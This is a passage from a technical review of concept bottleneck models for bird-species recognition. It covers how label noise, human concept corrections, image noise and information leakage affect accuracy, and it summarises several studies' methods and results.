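| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, correcting every concept still left the model less accurate than an undamaged model with no corrections. In a plain CBM, the concept predictor has no influence once all its scores have been replaced, so the remaining errors must come from the label predictor, which had learned the wrong meaning for some concepts. The mechanism is the same as in the curved-beak example, with random label errors in place of poor grounding.

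But random errors simulate ungrounded scores poorly. A model that predicts every concept from the head makes consistent mistakes, which the label predictor can learn to use, so its species accuracy may stay high. The 4.0% figure therefore doesn't measure how poor grounding affects class predictions.

Park and colleagues also tested wrong corrections. A few of them reduced accuracy only slightly in a model trained on clean labels, but much more in models trained on noisy labels.

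Label noise mostly harmed a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average for all 112 concepts. About 23% were susceptible. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% for susceptible concepts and 98.6% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the species prediction were all susceptible.

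The researchers suspect that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. Another explanation is that they are mostly the concepts a bird actually has. About a fifth of CUB's concepts are present in a typical bird, which is close to 23%. If 21% are present and 40% of the labels are flipped, "present" appears on

$$0.21 \times 0.6 + 0.79 \times 0.4 \approx 44\%$$

of the training labels. A network that can't detect a concept would then do best to answer "absent". That answer is right for the many absent concepts and wrong for the few present ones, which are also the ones most useful for recognising the species.

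Park and colleagues propose two remedies. During training, they use sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights $w$ at which small changes barely increase the loss:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho}\ \ell(w+\varepsilon).$$

This raised species accuracy by 3.9 points with 20% of the labels flipped and by 4.7 points with none flipped, so it seems to improve training in general rather than counter noise specifically. After training, the most uncertain concepts are corrected first. That is sensible for scores near 0.5, but a confident score based on the wrong body part would be among the last to be corrected.

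### Corrections by real people

People must notice that a concept is wrong before they can correct it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 342 people to each look at ten photographs of sparrows and decide which of two species each bird was. The CBM used only six concepts, such as "striped chest", and predicted the right species for eight of the ten birds.

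People working alone were right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 79% for those who saw the model's prediction, 82% for those who also saw its concepts, and 83% for those who could change the concepts. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and neither did significantly better than those who saw just the prediction.

Participants clearly responded to errors, changing 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, but they left most errors in place. They were right in 88% of the trials in which they changed at least one concept and in 79% of the others. Part of this difference may reflect greater effort, since 35% of participants never changed anything.

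In a second experiment, 363 people looked for fraudulent emails using vaguer concepts, such as time pressure. They again changed wrong concepts more often than right ones (22% versus 9%), but their accuracy didn't improve in the trials where they made changes.

The sparrow experiment tested corrections under favourable conditions, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. They didn't compare models with more and less accurate concepts, so we can't tell from the experiment how much poor grounding reduces the benefit of corrections. Compared with people who saw only the model's prediction, those who used the corrections were slightly less confident that it could outperform a novice. Bogani and colleagues suggest that seeing concept errors may have reduced these users' trust.

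### Noisy pictures and new backgrounds

The best evidence on ordinary image changes comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They trained models on clean pictures and tested them on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. In one test, using only a quarter of CUB's concepts, a CEM identified the species in 74.4% of clean pictures, but in only 24.1% when the noise affected 5% of the pixels.

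Even with every concept corrected, the CEM was still much less accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. The corrected scores were the same in both cases, so the remaining loss of accuracy must come from the vectors. When a person sets "black wing" to "present", the CEM passes on its vector for a present black wing, which it computed from the noisy picture. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

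A plain CBM doesn't have this problem. Once someone has corrected all its concept scores, the label predictor receives the same scores for a noisy picture as for its clean version. But with so few concepts, those scores often aren't enough to identify the species. The plain CBM's accuracy on clean pictures was only 56.5%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues combine the advantages of both designs in MixCEM. Each concept has a pair of fixed vectors $\bar c_i^{\pm}$, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every picture. The model adds information from the picture, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$, in proportion to its confidence:

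$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

The entropy $H$ is 1 when the concept score $\hat p_i$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. At a score of 0.95, the entropy is about 0.29, so the model keeps 71% of the picture's contribution. At 0.5, the model keeps none of it and uses only the fixed vector. Noise tends to make the scores less certain, which reduces the contribution of a damaged picture.

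MixCEM reached 74.5% on clean pictures and 29.7% with noise on 5% of the pixels. Its advantage over the CEM was larger after corrections, and it showed similar improvements with blurring, lower resolution and small rotations or shifts. Still, a model that loses 45 points to this much noise is hardly robust. The design also depends on the model's confidence reflecting how reliable its predictions are. If the model confidently predicts wing colour from the head, the entropy is low and the picture's contribution remains.

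They also used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that pairs each species with a typical background in the training pictures and removes that link in the test pictures. When only some of the concepts were available and all of those were corrected, MixCEM was over ten points more accurate than a CEM variant designed to respond well to interventions. With all concepts available and no corrections, a probabilistic CBM did better than MixCEM. The researchers credit both models' fixed vectors, which limit how much background information can reach the label predictor.

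These experiments measure the effect of different bottlenecks rather than grounding, because none compares otherwise similar models whose concepts come from the right and the wrong body parts. The experiments on correlated shapes and substituted bird attributes do address grounding, but their main results are about concept scores, not class predictions.

There is even less evidence for CBMs built on foundation models. Debole and colleagues did not test altered pictures. Their closest test used computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, which differ from most of CLIP's training images. On these scenes, CLIP's concept labels had a precision of 32% and a recall of 30%, but a label-free CBM still detected the target object with an F1 of 0.96. Class accuracy on familiar pictures can therefore remain high with very poor concepts, but we can't tell from this whether it would remain high if the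 pictures changed.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some class information outside the named concepts is necessary, although it has appeared so far as a fault. People can rarely list every attribute that matters for a task. If nobody has annotated scales, for example, a model restricted to the remaining concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles.

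The argument uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept's representation $\hat C_i$ leaks class information if it reveals more about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation can be split into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $R_i$, and if two conditions hold:

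$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $R$ contains the remainders for all concepts, and $-i$ stands for all concepts except $i$. The left condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders to contain all the information about the class that is in the image $X$ but not in the concepts. The right condition, localisation, requires the information specific to concept $i$ to be in the part that a person can correct.

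To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures class errors after setting every concept to its label. The model can reduce this loss by responding correctly to interventions and using the remainder for information the concepts leave out.

The experiment used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. One model had 500 extra unnamed numbers in its bottleneck, so it could leak a great deal. With the new loss, it recognised 73.3% of the species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Their concept scores were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939, and the leaky model benefited more from corrections.

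It even used the named concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five bottleneck values with the largest weights in each of the two models, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and the leaky model without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the ordinary CBM.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections ineffective. But some other leaky models hardly responded to corrections until Espinosa Zarlenga added the new loss, so the training method matters. Successful corrections also don't prove that concepts are grounded. An ordinary network trained with the new loss, but without any loss for predicting concepts, also became more accurate when someone set selected internal values to the concept labels. These values came to resemble the concepts, with an average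 AUC of 0.81, but nothing in the training required them to depend on the right part of the bird.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can weaken interventions when images change and can help a model exploit misleading correlations, but sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. Shortcuts are nevertheless a central question for concept-based models. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign and don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They argue that researchers must first find out where the information comes from and whether the concept scores remain grounded.

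The two conditions for benign leakage can't establish whether a model reads a concept from the right part of the image, because localisation here refers to a place in the model's representation, not in the image. A model could compute its "black wing" value entirely from the bird's head and still meet both conditions, as long as that value matched the label.
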